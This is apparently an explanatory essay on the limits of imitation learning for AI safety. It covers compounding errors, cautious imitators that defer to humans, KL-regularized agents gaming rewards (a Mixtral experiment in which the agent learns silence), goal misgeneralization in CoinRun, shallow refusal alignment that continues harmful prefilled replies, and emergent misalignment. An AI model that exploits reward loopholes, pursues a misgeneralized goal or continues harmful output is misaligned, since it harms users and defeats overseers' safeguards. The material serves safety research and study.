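A low error rate on the expert's states guarantees nothing about other states, and the H²ε bound holds despite this only because it assumes a limit on how bad any single step can be. If an imitator departs from the trusted person's behavior in one run out of a million, and people run it a million times a day, it will depart about once a day. The error rate doesn't show whether the result will be a typing error or a disaster.

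DAgger's labels can cover the learner's own mistakes, but if the world has changed, they help only if the expert knows what to do in the new situation. A driver who can say how to steer back into the lane may not know what to do in a situation no person has been in, such as acting through thousands of copies at once.

Some alignment proposals depend on imitation remaining accurate outside the situations the AI was trained on. For example, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers an AI that learns, from a small amount of extra training, to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. The AI would then do much of the work of solving alignment by itself.

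Running an imitation for a long time creates the same difficulty even if each day looks ordinary. If an imitated researcher has a 0.1% chance per working day of going off course and never recovers, the chance that it is still on course after ten years of 250 working days is 8%. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss doesn't get worse with the horizon, but it is stated in terms of the number of demonstrations, each as long as the run. Nobody has recordings of a researcher working for ten years in the position of an AI. Real researchers also learn and change their minds in that time, so a record of their behavior now may not show what they would do later.

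### A partial copy can be worse than none

Christiano's main objection is that machines will usually be unable to copy people exactly. In his example, a person takes about 3 seconds to stack blocks, and the pile collapses in 5% of attempts. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time. One such measure is the reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, with the person as the teacher. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3, because the person fails 5% of the time. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. Language model students seldom have this problem, because they can usually produce any text that their teacher can.

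The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. A measure that counted slow and fast stacking as equivalent would give the right result, but someone would have to decide in advance which differences matter. Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximizing a score, such as a person's rating of how well the robot reproduced the intended behavior. But maximizing a score brings back some of the risks that made imitation attractive.

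Partial copying can also be dangerous when the copy lacks something that made the original behavior safe. For example, the student driving models in Nguyen and colleagues' work copied their expert's close passes without its access to the exact speeds of other cars.

### Handing control back when unsure

An imitator could let the person it imitates act whenever it can't predict what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove guarantees for such a system without assuming that the task ever restarts. DAgger's theory lets the learner fail and try again, which doesn't help when a failure, such as a car crash, can't be undone.

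Their imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. The weight rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well. The imitator takes a model seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all higher-ranked ones. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. For example, three models might disagree about how a driver would react to a strange obstacle:

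| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Model C | 70% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Imitator | 60% | 10% | 5% | 75% |

The remaining 25% is the chance that the imitator lets the driver decide. In a familiar situation the models agree, so this chance is close to zero.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent chooses four features of each restaurant at random, with different probabilities for each client, and a client quits after finding strong evidence that the probabilities are wrong. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation at three-eighths of the steps,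 so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of the steps where help could have been useful.

The theory gives two main assurances. Let w be the initial weight of the model that exactly matches the demonstrator. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator always takes that model seriously, and it then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The requests for help also become rarer. If θₜ is the chance of a request at step t and there are |A| possible actions, the expected value of Σₜ θₜ³ is at most

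|A|(24/w + 12)/α³.

This bound is extremely loose. For the travel agent, it is about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. It also allows the total number of requests to grow without limit. For example, a 1/√t chance of a request at step t would satisfy the bound, but the requests would never stop.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious but increases the number of requests. To set α well, the designer has to estimate w. The demonstrator must also match one of the models exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. In practice, a system might compare several trained networks, as ThriftyDAgger does, but these could all make the same mistake. For example, several copies of Pomerleau's network, each trained with the ditch on the right, might confidently agree on the wrong steering when the ditch was on the left. Even a well-timed request helps only if the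 person knows the answer, and the system will tend to ask most often in strange situations, where the person may also have the least experience.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers also use imitation to restrain systems that pursue rewards. They first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalizing it for departing from the original model. The penalty is usually the reverse KL divergence, with the original model standing in for the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to an imitator while behaving completely differently from the person the imitator was trained on.

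A careful imitator can't rule out everything that the person it imitates would never do. Suppose that, in an unprecedented situation, it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a disastrous plan that the person would never follow. If the imitator chooses its own actions, it will almost never follow the plan. A reward-seeking agent that always follows the plan incurs a penalty of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which is within a total allowance of 20. If developers could measure the penalty against the real person instead of the imitator, it would be infinite.

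Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any model, there is another that makes identical predictions until some new event happens and then predicts actions that earn a high reward. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so their relative weight depends only on program length. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then follows a near-optimal plan therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. Δ is small if both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

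Collecting more demonstrations hardly helps. The simplest events stop being new once they have occurred, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral model wrote the student's. A separate program rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. The penalty was based on how much the agent differed from Mixtral. With an allowance of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

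Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, even though they left a smaller allowance per token. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated Mixtral's original teacher above the silent one 89% of the time.

With an allowance of 10, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same. That allowance permits behavior to which Mixtral gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern that the imitator hadn't ruled out. It doesn't show that high-reward plans are generally simple, which the theory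 also depends on. The outcome was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

These results are consistent with Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a tiny probability is fairly safe if it follows its own predictions. The danger comes from adding a process that searches among all the plans to which the imitator gives any probability.

The cautious imitator from the travel-agent test would solve this problem in theory. As long as the correct model is among the candidates it keeps, it never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a limit on departures from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on departures from the person. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for large models. A system restrained in this way would also sometimes need to ask for help, and might not be able to perform far above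 human level.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can stop acting sensibly, as when a cloned driving policy lets a van drift into a field, or it can act capably but toward the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a *capability* failure and the second *goal misgeneralization*. The paper describes the second as potentially more dangerous, because the agent's skill can take it to arbitrarily bad states.

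Langosco and colleagues' best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training levels had many different layouts, but none separated reaching the coin from reaching the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

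The wrong goal can be something other than a place. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. It could not have learned from its training whether color or shape mattered.

These agents learned from rewards, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the problem as affecting learning algorithms in general, even when the designer's specification is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with *specification gaming*, where a system exploits a poor choice of reward. Imitation has no explicit reward to exploit, but demonstrations can be just as ambiguous as rewards. Players would produce the same recordings whether they wanted the coin or wanted to reach the end of the level, so a clone could learn either goal and make no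 errors on those recordings.

Making a system more capable may not make it safer in unfamiliar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is desirable. Improving the world model reduces capability failures, but if the model of what is desirable is wrong, the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

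Changing the training objective may help more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the reward achieved and the best possible. Suppose the coin is at the end of every level except one in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end still gets 99.9% of the best average reward, so training for average reward may not improve it further. Its regret in the unusual level is as large as possible, so training to reduce worst-case regret penalizes this behavior.

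The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but approximately minimizing worst-case regret can't. In simple grid worlds, the regret-based methods were also more robust, though they didn't always find the policy described by the theory. They still need at least one training situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior. For example, if the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that always runs to the end has no regret in any of them.

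### Refusals that stop after a few words

Language models can also lack demonstrations of recovery. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply starts harmfully, the model may continue it much as it would have without the safety training.

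The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.1% and the rest has a probability of 90% once the reply has begun, the complete reply has a probability of 0.09%. A test in which the model writes every reply from the start will therefore seldom reveal that the model tends to continue a harmful reply once it has begun. Similarly, testing a driving model only on images taken from the center of the road doesn't show how it steers after it has drifted.

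Qi and colleagues explain why the usual training leaves this gap. People asked to write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, which could in principle include such cases. But once the model reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never starts to comply, so training has almost no such replies to correct.

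The researchers created the missing examples artificially, starting each with part of a harmful answer and then switching to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers so that the model would remain useful. The training reduced how often the model continued a harmful opening from about half the time to less than 5%, with little loss of quality on ordinary requests. As with the altered camera images used to train cars, the designers had to anticipate which bad states the model might reach. The new model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

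Later work suggests other ways to extend refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which a model sees its training examples. Averaged over three models, a measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models' internal activity distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as a reply gets longer, but mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The information needed to stop may therefore be present even when the model continues a harmful reply.

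### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, often on a narrow task. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on a broad range of other questions, though not equally on all of them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the effect spreads and why it is uneven.

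Researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the test questions, which suggests that training had altered something the model uses to answer both. The model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. For one of the narrow tasks, changing the learning schedule didn't produce a model that behaved clearly better elsewhere while still fitting the training examples equally well.

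One possible explanation resembles causal confusion, though this is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. If every training example contains a bad answer to one kind of question, the examples fit both the rule "give bad answers to this kind of question" and the rule "write like someone who gives bad answers". Only the second rule would affect unrelated questions. If this explanation is right, a training prompt that gives a legitimate reason for the bad answers should reduce the spread to unrelated questions, because the answers would be weaker evidence that the writer generally gives bad answers. The internal overlap is compatible with this explanation, but it could also arise if the two kinds of question share much of the network.

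### How much broad training helps

Early clones learned from a few minutes or hours of demonstrations. Large language models learn from so much text that many situations new to an earlier system are familiar to them. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps with safety. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the harmful requests in their test. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2%. The model had apparently learned from ordinary text how a refusal should continue.

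However, the model in the same experiment rarely used that knowledge until someone else wrote the first words. Broad training also weakens the original safety argument, which depended on imitating a trusted person. A large collection of text includes work by many untrustworthy people, and the model can learn to imitate them too.

Some situations will still be new. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. More text can describe what an AI system should do in a position that no person has occupied, but it can't supply recordings of a person doing it. A large dataset may also lack the right kind of variety. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels made a large difference, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.
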